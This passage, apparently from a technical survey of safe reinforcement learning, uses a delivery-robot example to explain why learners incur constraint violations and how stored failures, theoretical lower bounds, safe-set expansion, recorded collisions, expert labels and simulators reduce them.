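| Point robot, reach a goal | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Point robot, push a box | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Hopper | 2.23 ± 3.15 | 0.33 ± 0.39 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
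| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |

The improvement is clear in the goal task, but in the pushing and hopper tasks the difference is smaller than the spread between seeds. The strongest version of the claim is that learning the feasibility function from data inherently keeps a policy from reaching zero violations. The half-cheetah result also counts against this, because FPI averaged 0.00 violations there even though it does not deliberately produce violations.

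In four tasks, Yang and colleagues also measured the critic's error by comparing its predictions for 100,000 states from the trained policies with values computed from recorded trajectories. FDPI's errors formed a sharp peak around zero, while FPI's were more spread out. These are absolute errors, but the theorem bounds relative errors in states where a violation is certain. The measurement therefore supports the general idea more than the formula.

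Producing more violations sometimes made the results worse. When the dual policy became active at 50% safe state-action pairs instead of 95%, the average cost over eight tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.020, on a scale where an unconstrained learner scores 1. Raising the divergence limit from 5 to 10 increased it to 0.060. Most of that came from a single task in which a car pushes a box, where the reward also dropped to almost nothing. Violations seem to help mainly when they resemble something the main policy might do.

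Yang and colleagues intend FDPI for training in a simulator, where the extra violations cause no damage and only the final policy has to be safe. On the physical delivery robot, the dual policy would start driving it into shelves just as the main policy became reliable. For learning on a physical machine, they suggest adding methods that confine violations to a model of the environment.

### Replaying stored failures

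A learner can instead keep its old collisions and train on them more often, which adds no new violations. Yang and colleagues argue that reweighting old samples has limited effect when the critical ones are rare, but they don't test this. FPI's replay buffer, the memory of past steps from which the networks learn, had room for all 2 million steps of a run, so it never discarded a violation. But violations made up less than 1% of those steps, so a random batch of 256 contained fewer than three on average. Heavier sampling could fix FPI's late spikes if they come from having too few violations in each batch, but not if they come from a lack of violations near the current policy.

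A stored collision remains a valid record of the environment. If the robot hit a shelf after turning left at full speed, the same turn would probably still cause a collision. The recursion also uses the current policy's next action, so old steps can help estimate its risk. However, they don't include routes that no earlier policy took.

The prioritised replay method of Schaul and colleagues picks stored step i with probability

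P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

where p_i is the size of the network's last recorded error on that step, plus a small constant, and α sets how strongly the error matters. In the earlier example of one collision among 100,000 stored steps, suppose the error is 1 on the collision and 0.01 everywhere else. With α = 0.6, the collision comes up about once in 25 batches, instead of once in 390 under uniform sampling. The method also scales down the updates from steps it oversamples, and by the end of training this correction is complete. The average update is then the same as with uniform sampling, so prioritising helps the critic learn from a collision sooner but gives it no new information.

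Replay priority depends on error, so a collision's priority falls once the critic has learned to predict it. If training on safe runs later erodes that estimate, the priority stays low until the collision happens to be replayed, because the method updates errors only for the steps it replays. Chance events can instead be replayed too often. If a wheel slips on one pass in a hundred and the robot crashes, the error on that step never disappears, so the method keeps replaying it. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to noise.

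Storing failures in a separate buffer guards against forgetting more directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot and draw 80% of each training batch from a buffer of samples that led to failures, because they expect the critic to forget earlier failures as the policy improves. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) oversamples unsafe steps for the same reason, and the intrinsic fear model also learns from stored failures. Ju and colleagues' robot withstood pushes and noise better than robots trained with two comparison methods, but their experiments don't isolate the buffer's effect.

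Oversampling also distorts the probabilities. Suppose that braking from a certain speed in front of a shelf ends in a collision one time in ten. If the learner replays each collision nine times as often as each safe stop, it trains on equal numbers of both and estimates the risk at 50%. *Replay For Safety* (2021) uses this bias deliberately to produce a cautious policy. A designer with a budget of 0.01 collisions per run would have to correct the bias with weights, or the critic's output could not be compared with the budget.

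Keeping old failures for a long time can also cause errors, because they overrepresent places where the robot used to drive badly. *Learning to be Safe* used a smaller buffer that stayed closer to the current policy, because this seemed to give better estimates of the failure probability in practice. A designer could keep a small permanent store of failures alongside a buffer of recent steps, but would still have to choose how much weight to give each.

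Failures from early in training can contain a lot of information about where the final policy is likely to fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) spent about 300,000 episodes training a simulated humanoid to stand. From random starting positions, the trained humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. They then trained a predictor on the falls of earlier, weaker versions and used it to choose dangerous starting positions, which reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a fall to 33.

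A weaker agent's falls provide much less information about how often the final agent will fail than about which starting positions are risky. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a risk that is the product of two factors, one for the starting position and one for the agent's overall skill. The first can be estimated quickly from a weaker agent's many falls, but the second requires new runs with the final agent. Even with the predictor, it took 15,000 new episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Random testing would have needed 510,000.

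Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning every starting position that had caused a fall during training. This often found falls much faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid, which had learned to handle every stored position though it still fell from others.

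## Why some violations are unavoidable without prior knowledge

So far, the delivery robot has learned about collisions by having them, and the methods differ mainly in how much it learns from each one. Better methods can reduce the number of collisions but can't eliminate them, because some hazards look exactly like harmless things until the robot acts on them. Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can tell the two apart beforehand.

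### Two workshops that look the same

Suppose two workshops each have a doorway with a curtain of plastic strips across it. In workshop A the doorway is open, and driving through the strips saves the robot a long detour. In workshop B a locked door is right behind the strips, and the robot hits the door if it drives through them. The strips are too light to press the bumper, and the robot's sensors return the same readings in both workshops until it drives into the curtain.

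Let q be the probability that the robot tries the curtain at some point during training. Up to that point its observations are the same in A as in B, so q is the same in both, whatever algorithm it runs. In B, the expected number of collisions is at least q. In A, the robot misses the short cut with probability 1 − q, so if the short cut is worth g in total reward, it loses at least (1 − q)g on average. Together,

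expected collisions in B + (expected loss in A)/g ≥ 1

With q = 0.1, the robot has at least 0.1 expected collisions in B and gives up at least 90% of the gain in A. A better critic or a different multiplier rule can change q, but the expected number of collisions in B plus the fraction of the gain given up in A is still at least 1.

A robot that already knows the detour is safe can always take it and never collide in either workshop. It loses g if it is in A and nothing if it is in B. Avoiding collisions conflicts with learning only when the designer also wants the robot to find the short cut wherever there is one.

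Violations are harder to avoid when a robot has no safe behaviour to fall back on. A legged robot first set on its feet may have no command known to keep it upright, and switching off its motors also makes it fall. If exactly one of five commands is safe and nothing distinguishes them in advance, a robot that tries them in random order falls twice on average before finding the safe one.

The argument is about the worst case, regardless of how likely workshop B is. If the designer knows that one curtain in a thousand hides a locked door, always trying the curtain causes an expected 0.001 collisions. Most designers would accept that, but it relies on knowledge the robot didn't have. A positive cost budget, unlike a budget of 0, also leaves room to test the curtain. With d = 0.01, one collision at the curtain uses up the allowance for 100 runs, and the robot can then go back to the detour.

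### A safe start that teaches nothing

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a more general version of this result. They study online learning, where a learner picks one action per round and its choice has no effect on later rounds. The learner must satisfy an unknown constraint in every round, with high probability, while keeping its regret low. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the loss from always playing the best safe action. They assume the learner starts with a set of actions known to be safe, because otherwise it could violate the constraint in the first round.

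Their learner keeps a list of every constraint function that still fits the feedback, and plays only actions that all of them permit. Each round's feedback can rule out some of these functions, which may permit more actions, so the safe set can grow from where it started.

The safe set can stop growing before it includes the best safe action. Suppose the learner already knows the constraint's exact value for every action in the set, and for each action outside it, some function still on the list forbids that action. More rounds then add no information that would enlarge the set. If every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least c, the regret after T rounds is at least cT. In the earlier example, the short cut between two shelves was worth 0.06 reward per run, so if it were safe but the robot could never establish this, the robot would lose 60 units of reward over 1,000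 runs.

Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the constraint is linear and the only action known to be safe is the zero vector. Every linear function is 0 there, so repeating that action forever gives no information about the slope. The delivery robot would be in the same position if it stayed parked at the dock. The class of possible constraints in the example is easy to learn, which shows that the obstacle comes from the starting set of safe actions.

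Binary costs make a learner much more likely to stall, unable to expand its set of known safe actions. If the feedback measures how far an action is from violating the constraint, the learner can start from a small ball of safe actions, estimate the slope inside it and work out which actions outside it are also safe. Sridharan and Yoo use this approach to obtain regret of order √T for linear constraints, up to logarithmic factors, with a bound inversely proportional to the ball's radius. They also allow a 0-or-1 signal, but the frequency of 1s must depend on that distance, so some 1s appear while the constraint still holds. A bumper gives a 0 for every safe action in every workshop, so the learner can't use its readings to enlarge the safe set unless the designer adds an assumption that links untried actions to tried ones.

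Sridharan and Yoo leave reinforcement learning to future work. Their impossibility result still applies there, because a problem with one step per episode is a special case of a Markov decision process. The positive results are harder to extend, since a robot's action also affects which states it will be in next.

### One violation per unsafe action

If the designer accepts some violations, it matters how many a learner needs. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) count them for binary costs. They start with a multi-armed bandit, a problem with K actions (called arms) and no states. Each pull of arm a causes damage with an unknown probability μ_a, and the arm is unsafe if μ_a is above 0.

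The learner can pull any remaining arm, and it permanently drops an arm the first time that arm causes a violation. It never drops a safe arm, because safe arms never cause violations. Each unsafe arm can cause only one violation, so M unsafe arms cause at most M violations, however long the learner runs.

Castellano and colleagues also bound the exposure, which is the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. The number of pulls until the first damage has a geometric distribution with mean 1/μ_a, so

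expected exposure ≤ Σ 1/μ_a

where the sum runs over the unsafe arms. With three unsafe arms whose damage rates are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the bound is 1 + 2 + 10 = 13. At most three of those pulls cause damage. The mildest arm accounts for most of the exposure, because it usually does no harm and so takes longest to expose.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, whereas regret in a bandit keeps growing as long as the learner plays. Castellano and colleagues take this as a sign that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one, because a single cost of 1 shows that an arm is unsafe, while comparing two average rewards takes more and more samples.

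However, the learner can't tell when it has finished. A short cut with a damage rate of 0.001 has a 74% chance of causing no damage in 300 tries, and a robot that stops training at that point still has the short cut on its list. To know when to stop, the designer would need to know a lower limit on the damage rates of unsafe actions.

The rule also tolerates no risk at all. In a workshop where people walk about, every route probably has some small chance of a collision, and a robot that drops routes at the first collision would eventually have none left. Castellano and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which an arm is unsafe only if its damage rate exceeds a limit μ. The learner drops an arm once the evidence for a rate of μ outweighs the evidence for a slightly lower rate μ − ε by a factor of 1/α. A smaller α makes it less likely to discard a safe arm. The expected exposure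 is then at most

M(1 + ln(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε))

where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins with those probabilities.

Tolerating some collisions means the learner needs more of them to identify an unsafe route. With μ = 0.01, ε = 0.005 and α = 0.05, it has to distinguish a route that causes one collision per 100 runs from one that causes one per 200. Each collision doubles the evidence ratio and each clean run lowers it by about 0.5%, so the ratio needs at least five collisions to reach 20, even on a route that always ends in one. For a route barely over the limit, the bound allows about 1,540 runs and 15 collisions, compared with one collision under zero tolerance.

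### When the damage comes later

A robot moves between states, and an action that looks harmless may leave it with no way out. Castellano and colleagues handle this with a table that has one entry B(s,a) for each state and action. Every entry starts at 0, meaning "presumed safe". After each step the learner updates the entry it has just used:

B(s,a) ← B(s,a) + log(1 − D) + max B(s′,a′)

Here D is 1 if damage occurred, and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′. Damage gives log 0, which is −∞. Without damage, the entry drops to −∞ only if every action in the next state is already at −∞. A correct entry of −∞ therefore marks an unviable state-action pair, after which nothing the robot does can rule out failure. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) uses an earlier version in which damage ends the episode, as it does for the delivery robot. It shows that a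 policy's entry is 0 exactly when the policy's probability of ever failing from that pair onward is 0.

Unlike a neural safety critic, the table doesn't forget. An entry at −∞ stays there through any number of clean runs.

The delay between an unviable action and the damage is the lag L. Castellano and colleagues define it by sorting the doomed states into layers. In the first layer, every action may cause damage at once. In the second, every action may lead to the first, and so on, and L is the number of layers. For the robot that takes a corner 50 steps before it hits a shelf, the lag is about 50. The learner can condemn a state in the second layer only after it has condemned one in the first, so it works backwards from the damage one layer at a time. The expected exposure is at most

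(L + 1)(|S||A|/ρ) log(|S||A| + 1)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. (With natural logarithms, this is slightly too small, because the proof replaces the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … by a logarithm that is below it. The correction adds less than 0.6 to the last factor.)

The bound is loose, as Castellano and colleagues acknowledge, because the proof counts every sample the learner takes as an exposure, including samples of safe actions. For the simulated robot in their experiment, which has 28,224 state-action pairs, the bound is almost 580,000 exposures even with ρ = 1 and L = 1. The formula is mainly useful for showing that the exposure is finite and what makes it grow.

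The analysis also assumes that the learner can query any state-action pair, see a single transition, and then jump to any other pair, which a physical robot can't do. Suppose a fast turn leads into a chain of 50 states with five actions each. Every action leads to the next state, except in the last state, where every action causes a collision. With queries, only the five actions in the last state cause damage. The learner can mark the other 245 pairs as unsafe by observing one transition from each and looking up the next state in its table, without driving the rest of the way to the collision.

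A real robot that enters the chain must follow it to the end. If it updates the table once per step and then discards the data, it marks only one new state-action pair as unsafe per run, so it needs 251 collisions to mark the whole chain and the turn that leads into it. If it stores its transitions and chooses a different action in each state on each run, it has all the data it needs after five collisions and can mark the chain and the turn by replaying that data. With a long lag, keeping old data can therefore reduce collisions more than the bound suggests. A robot could also give up the fast turn after the first collision, but it would then avoid the turn even in a workshop where one of the untried actions would have prevented the collision.

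The experiment trained the table on two million ordinary episodes, in which a simulated robot moves at constant speed in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot starts each episode from a random state and picks at random among the actions still presumed safe. An agent that then learned to reach a goal using only permitted actions succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage tested. An ordinary learner succeeded in only 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. This comparison does not count the collisions from the two million episodes used to train the table.

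### When the cost itself is noisy

A single cost signal of 1 proves that an action is unsafe only if safe actions never produce a 1. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) considers a harder case, in which the learner sees only noisy readings of each state's cost. The cost lies between 0 and 1, and a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold τ. For a legged robot, the cost could be its tilt in a given pose and τ the largest permitted tilt. The paper measures violation by adding up any excess over τ across all steps.

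If a learner's expected regret stays below T/24 in every environment, there is provably an environment in which its expected violation is at least of order √(ST). Here T is the total number of steps, S is the number of states, and each step earns at most 1 unit of reward. The bound does not apply to a robot that sits still in a safe place, because its expected regret is far above T/24 in some environments.

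The proof is a noisy version of the two workshops. Many rooms lead off a branching corridor. One is safe but gives no reward, and each of the others gives a reward of 1 per step. In the first world, all the rooms with a reward exceed the threshold by a small amount Δ, while in the second, one of them is exactly at the threshold and therefore allowed. A learner with low regret has to find the allowed room if it exists, but distinguishing its readings from those of the others takes on the order of 1/Δ² visits. If Δ is on the order of √(S/T), the search lasts for all T steps of training, and an excess of √(S/T) per step adds up to √(ST).

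The square root understates how often the learner is unsafe. In the first world, there is at least a 6% chance that the learner spends at least half its episodes in unsafe rooms, however long it trains. The number of unsafe steps therefore grows in proportion to T, and the total violation grows more slowly only because each step exceeds the limit by a tiny amount. The construction doesn't apply to a bumper with a budget of 0, since one contact is enough to show that a room is unsafe. It applies when the designer sets a limit on the probability of collision and a doorway's collision rate is close to that limit.

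A clear gap between safe and unsafe costs removes the difficulty. Xiong and colleagues analyse a learner that treats each state as safe until its readings show otherwise. If an unsafe state exceeds τ by at least g, then after about

8 ln(SK/δ)/g²

visits the learner recognises it and avoids it from then on, where K is the number of episodes and δ the permitted chance of error. With 100 states, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, that is about 540 visits for g = 0.5 and 54,000 for g = 0.05. More training adds almost nothing, since K appears only inside the logarithm. This is why Xiong and colleagues describe the violation as independent of T, although strictly it still grows with ln K. There is no conflict with the lower bound, in which the gap shrinks as T grows.

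Their upper bound has a second part, S²AH², for unexpected transitions, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. When an action leads to a state that the learner has never seen it lead to at that step, the learner's plan for the rest of the episode may fail. With 100 states, five actions and 100 steps per episode, this part alone is 500 million. Ten thousand such episodes contain a million steps, so the bound does not rule out a violation at every step.

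### Only the actions close to the intended policy

All these counts are for a learner that has to find every unsafe action. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, argue that this is usually unnecessary. They start from a nominal policy, the behaviour the designer would want if there were no danger, and let the robot take the permitted action closest to it. The learner then only has to find the unsafe actions that are closer to the nominal policy than any safe action is, which they call the critical set.

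Suppose the nominal policy takes a corner at 1.0 metres per second, but the robot can avoid the shelf only at 0.8 or below. The best safe speed is 0.8, which is 0.2 away from the nominal speed, so the critical set runs from just above 0.8 to 1.2. If the learner wrongly believes that 1.5 is safe, the robot still picks 0.8 because it is closer to the nominal speed. With speeds in steps of 0.1 up to 2.0, 12 speeds are unsafe, but only four of them are critical.

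Massiani and colleagues assume that the learner's permitted set contains the best safe action in each state. They prove that the robot then behaves correctly in every state from which it can still avoid failure if and only if the set contains no critical pair. The robot explores enough by following the nominal policy as far as the current estimate permits, because doing so keeps leading it into the critical set until the learner has excluded that set. In the corner example, a robot that starts with all speeds permitted finds the speed 0.8 after at most four collisions.

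They tested the idea on a toy system with a one-dimensional state and action. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that infers values at untried points from nearby tried ones, estimated which actions were safe. Over 20 training episodes of at most ten steps each, the robot collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last in episode 15. The safe set it learned was 43% smaller than the true one, but its actions differed from the best safe actions by only 2% of the action range on average and 10% at most.

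The five collision-free episodes at the end are weak evidence by themselves, since under the formula for runs without a collision they rule out only failure rates above 45%. Comparing the learned policy with the true safe set, which is known for a system this small, gives better evidence. The policy was safe from nearly every state where safety was possible.

Training also began with a cautious estimate of the permitted set, which represented a controller that a designer trusts around one operating point, and each episode started in a state that the current estimate covered. The robot still failed four times as the estimate expanded. The critical set therefore reduces the number of hazards a robot has to discover, but the two-world argument still applies to each hazard within it.

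How much it saves depends on whether the nominal policy stays fixed. In a second test, the nominal policy chose actions uniformly at random, so every unsafe action was critical and the learner had to recover almost the entire safe set. Reinforcement learning falls between these two cases because the intended policy changes with every update. If the reward later moves the intended corner speed from 1.0 to 1.5, all 12 unsafe speeds become critical, including eight that the robot did not need to exclude before.

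### From tables to continuous robots

The exposure bounds treat each state-action pair as a separate experiment, which is impractical for a real machine. Castellano and colleagues' table for a simulated robot has 28,224 entries, covering two position coordinates, a heading and an action. Halving the cell width in all four dimensions would make the table 16 times larger. A robot with ten such dimensions and 20 cells in each would have about 10 trillion entries. If one in a billion could cause damage directly, a learner that tested them all would need about 10,000 violations. With continuous states and no assumption about how neighbouring points relate, no finite number of violations would be enough.

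Real learners generalise, and a small assumption can prevent many violations. If the corner example allows speeds up to 2.0 in steps of 0.01, and the unknown limit is 1.0, a table learner that tests every speed collides 100 times. A learner built on the assumption that going faster is never safer can start slowly, speed up by 0.01 at a time and stop at the first collision. Generalising helped in the same way in the toy system of Massiani and colleagues. Even a coarse table with 20 states and 20 actions has 400 entries, about twice the number of samples the Gaussian process needed.

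Generalising from a collision can also rule out safe actions. The agent trained with Castellano and colleagues' table stayed farther from the obstacle than the ordinary learner did. The grid is a likely reason, because one collision anywhere in a cell excludes the action that caused it from the whole cell, even from parts where that action would have been safe.

Generalising from safe runs is more dangerous. Suppose the robot has driven through 500 open doorways and then comes to a closed glass door, which its range sensor barely detects. A table would have a separate entry for this door, with a visit count of zero. A neural critic returns an estimate near 0, just as it does for the open doorways. Conservative safety critics raise estimates for unfamiliar inputs, but they may not raise this one, because the sensor readings from the glass door are so similar to those from an open doorway.

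For a continuous robot, the number of unavoidable violations probably depends less on the number of cells than on the number of hazards that the learner cannot infer from one another. After colliding with one shelf, the learner may be able to avoid all shelves. That collision won't help it avoid a table whose top is above the plane of a floor-level laser scanner, because the scanner detects only four thin legs with a clear path between them. The robot will hit the table's edge the first time it carries a load too tall to pass underneath.

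## Prior knowledge and outside data that replace violations on the robot

The delivery robot doesn't have to hit a table to learn that its scanner misses tabletops. Its designer can build in that knowledge, or the robot can use data collected earlier on a cheaper machine. Both reduce collisions on the real robot, provided that the knowledge also holds in its own workshop.

### Growing a safe set from measured margins

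The strongest guarantees require a few behaviours that are safe from the start and a sensor that measures the remaining safety margin. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, write this margin as q(x), where x is a decision such as a cornering speed, and count x as safe if q(x) ≥ 0. They assume q is smooth, meaning that the margins of two decisions differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the decisions. Their algorithm, GoOSE, takes noisy readings of q at decisions already known to be safe.

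A Gaussian process turns the readings into an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every decision. With high probability the true margin is at least μ(x) − βσ(x), where β sets the confidence level. GoOSE keeps the highest such lower bound l(x) found so far. A new decision x joins the safe set if some decision z already in the set satisfies

l(z) − L · distance(x, z) ≥ 0

Suppose a shelf stands half a metre beyond a corner. The robot starts braking at the corner and slows at 1 metre per second squared, so from speed v it stops after v²/2 metres, and the highest safe speed is 1.0 metres per second. The robot isn't given this information, but after each stop its range sensor measures the margin, which is the remaining distance to the shelf, to within 2 centimetres. The designer supplies a safe starting speed of 0.40 metres per second and L = 2, meaning that each extra 0.01 metres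 per second reduces the margin by at most 2 centimetres.

At a speed of 0.40, the sensor reads 0.42 metres, so the margin is at least 0.40 and the robot can safely go 0.40/2 = 0.20 faster. At 0.60, the margin is at least 0.30, so the robot can speed up to 0.75. It then reaches 0.84, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96, where the margin is too small to allow another increase of 0.01. The robot gets within 0.04 of the true limit without a collision, whereas a learner that knew only that going faster is never safer would have had to hit the shelf once.

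The result depends on L. If the designer sets L too low, at 0.5, the first reading permits every speed up to 1.20, and at 1.20 the robot is still moving at about 0.66 metres per second when it reaches the shelf. An L that is too large is safe but keeps the robot slower than necessary. With L = 20, the robot stops speeding up at 0.75.

GoOSE also avoids mapping parts of the safe set that the task doesn't need. An ordinary optimiser proposes a decision, and GoOSE runs it immediately if it is already in the safe set. Otherwise, GoOSE takes readings inside the set until it can either add the decision to the set or rule it out. When decisions are linked, as a robot's states are, a new one must also have a safe route there and back. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still relies on readings of a safety function. Its algorithm first takes readings at states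 from which the safe set could grow, and starts collecting reward only when little uncertainty remains inside the set.

### Why a bumper can't extend the set

With a bumper in place of the range sensor, the robot reads 0 at both 0.40 and 0.99 metres per second, so the reading doesn't show how close the limit is. Scoring a clean run as a margin of 1 would let GoOSE use this signal but wouldn't prevent a collision, because no finite L is correct for a signal that jumps at a single speed. With L = 2, the first clean run would permit 0.90, and a clean run at 0.90 would permit 1.40, at which the robot hits the shelf. With L = 20, the robot would speed up in steps of 0.05, which only delays the collision until it reaches 1.05.

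As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, extend safe sets to whole policies. Their learner knows the cost function in advance and has to find out how its actions move it, which for the delivery robot would mean having a map of the shelves but not knowing how well its brakes work. It starts with some policies that meet the budget d. It then repeatedly runs the safe policy whose outcome is most uncertain and updates its model of the robot's movement. A new policy π joins the safe set if some safe policy π′ satisfies

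P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

Here P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any model that fits the data, and D is an upper limit on how much the cost can rise if π replaces π′. Part of D is a sum over the steps of the episode of

min(L_c‖π(s) − π′(s)‖, 2C_max)

where L_c limits how steeply the cost can change and C_max is the largest possible cost. A binary cost jumps from 0 to 1, so L_c is infinite and every step at which the two policies differ adds 2 to D. With a budget of 0.01, a new policy could then differ from a safe one on at most 0.005 steps per run on average. As and colleagues mention a cost of 1 per collision as an example for robot navigation, but their assumption of a finite L_c excludes it.

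The condition is strict even for smooth costs. The rest of D grows with the square of the episode length, because a changed action also changes the robot's later positions. In an episode of 100 steps, with noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 and movement that changes one for one with the action, the new policy's actions can differ from the old ones by about one ten-millionth if 0.01 of the budget is unused. For large problems, As and colleagues therefore also offer a practical variant, which had significantly fewer violations in simulation than the methods they compared it with.

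*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, by Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), covers tasks where a successful trial gives a measurement, a crash gives only the fact that it happened, and the limit that separates them is unknown. For example, the delivery robot might measure how far its load tilts on each corner without knowing the tilt at which the load topples. Marco and colleagues fit one Gaussian process to both kinds of result, so successes raise the estimated limit and crashes lower it. They used this method to tune the jump of a physical four-legged robot. The method needs some crashes to locate the limit, so it is meant for failures that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

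### Recorded collisions

A designer without a margin sensor can give the learner examples of violations before training begins. Thananjeyan and colleagues pretrain their safety critic on recorded transitions (single steps from one state to the next), some of which contain violations. The recordings don't have to show anyone performing the task.

For the navigation tasks and the physical surgical arm, they started the robot in random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For two simulated tasks in which a gripper must lift one block without toppling the others, they guided the gripper towards that block and added random noise to its movements once it was close.

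| Task | Recorded transitions | With a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Physical arm among obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

On the block-lifting task, Thananjeyan and colleagues' method performed much worse without pretraining on the recordings. With pretraining but no further updates to the critic during the task, it performed only slightly worse than the full version. The method did well with 1,000 recorded transitions and clearly worse with fewer. If those 1,000 contained violations in the same proportion as the full set, about 18 examples of violations were enough.

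They plot violations over the course of training and summarise the results as the ratio (successes + 1)/(violations + 1). Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the physical arm, where they did three runs of each method. This gain is little evidence of the recordings' value, because most of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic in different ways.

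The ratio also leaves out the recorded failures. Suppose the arm succeeds 300 times and violates 9 times during training. Its ratio is 301/10, or about 30, but including the 649 recorded violations lowers it to 301/659, or less than 0.5. On a physical robot, recordings therefore reduce damage only if the recorded failures are gentler than uncontrolled ones or if several tasks share them. Both are realistic, since a person can drive the delivery robot into a shelf slowly, and the shelves stay in place when the route changes. In a second task on the physical arm, the forbidden zone was invisible and empty, so violations did no harm.

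A critic trained only on slow, gentle collisions has to extrapolate to fast ones, and it may greatly underestimate how far from a shelf the danger begins. A robot moving at a crawl can stop within a few centimetres, but at 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres.

A critic can miss violations even after hundreds of examples, as one did on the physical arm. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the critic's estimate was above its danger threshold when each violation happened. The estimate was above the threshold for 83% to 86% of violations in the simulated maze, depending on the version of the method, and for none on the physical arm. They conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck on the arm.

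Missing hazards are harder to detect because the recordings contain no sign of the omission. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) warns that safety filters built on learned models can confidently classify unfamiliar, risky situations as safe. It treats high model uncertainty as a possible hazard and calibrates the uncertainty threshold on data. This can protect a robot from a machine it has never seen, but not from the glass door described earlier, because the door looks familiar.

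### Labels from someone who already knows

A person can often tell that an action is dangerous without seeing the robot try it. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022), Bennett, Misra and Kallus let the learner query an oracle, such as a human expert, that labels a state-action pair as safe or unsafe. The learner explores using actions already established as safe, looks for regions where safety is uncertain, and requests labels there. Under the paper's assumptions, it never takes an unsafe action during training, and with high probability it ends with a nearly optimal safe policy.

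A label gives no more information than a bumper reading, but the learner can get one for an unsafe action without taking that action. To find the speed limit for the corner among 200 speeds, it can request a label for the middle speed, discard half the range, and repeat. This takes at most eight labels and no collisions. A robot that uses only its bumper would hit the shelf each time it tested a speed above the limit.

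Expert labels don't prevent violations where the expert is wrong. Someone who believes that the plastic strips hide an open doorway will label the short cut as safe, and the robot will hit the locked door. Answering queries also takes the expert's time, so Bennett and colleagues limit the number of queries. For a continuous robot, this limit depends on a reasonably simple class of safety rules that includes a correct one.

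In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used a simulated task where a car must avoid traps. They gave each learner 1,000 recorded steps, labelled unsafe if the car was inside a trap and safe otherwise. All the methods then failed less often, and their own method improved markedly. Some of this gain probably comes from the labels marking danger from the first step inside a trap, whereas the environment signals a failure only after 25 steps inside traps.

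### Failures on cheaper machines

In a simulator, a robot can collide as often as it needs to. *Learning to be Safe*, by Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, uses this to train a safety critic before the main task starts. The robot first practises in one set of tasks and environments, where it visits both safe and unsafe states. The critic then restricts the robot's actions while it learns a new task. In navigation, four-legged walking and in-hand manipulation, this method led to substantially fewer failures on the new task, such as falls and dropped objects, than standard methods did.

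The critic learns the simulator's risks, which can differ from the robot's. Suppose the simulated robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, but the real one, on a dusty floor, brakes at only 0.8. The speed limit for the corner is then 1.0 metre per second in the simulator but 0.89 on the real floor. The critic gives every speed from 0.90 to 1.00 a risk of 0, though the real robot hits the shelf at all of them. Collisions will eventually correct the critic if it keeps learning on the real robot, but not if the designer has frozen it.

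Small errors can also add up over a run. Let ε be the largest difference, in any state, between the simulated and real probability of any outcome of one step. Over H steps, the same policy's failure probabilities in the simulator and in reality can then differ by as much as

Hε

because at each step there is a chance of up to ε that the two runs part ways. For a run of 500 steps, keeping the difference below 0.01 requires ε ≤ 0.00002. Most real errors do less harm than this worst case, since a slightly wrong motor model hardly matters in the middle of an empty floor.

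Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, allow for the transfer error in advance. The designer states how far the real robot's movement can differ from the simulator's, then trains a cautious policy that meets the budget for every model within that range. If the real braking could be from 0.7 to 1.0, the cautious policy takes the corner at 0.83, which is slower than necessary but safe. If the designer wrongly assumes a range from 0.9 to 1.1, the policy takes the corner at 0.94 and hits the shelf.

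On the real robot, the learner proposes an action at each step t. The method, SOOPER, computes

Φ = (discounted cost so far) + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t)

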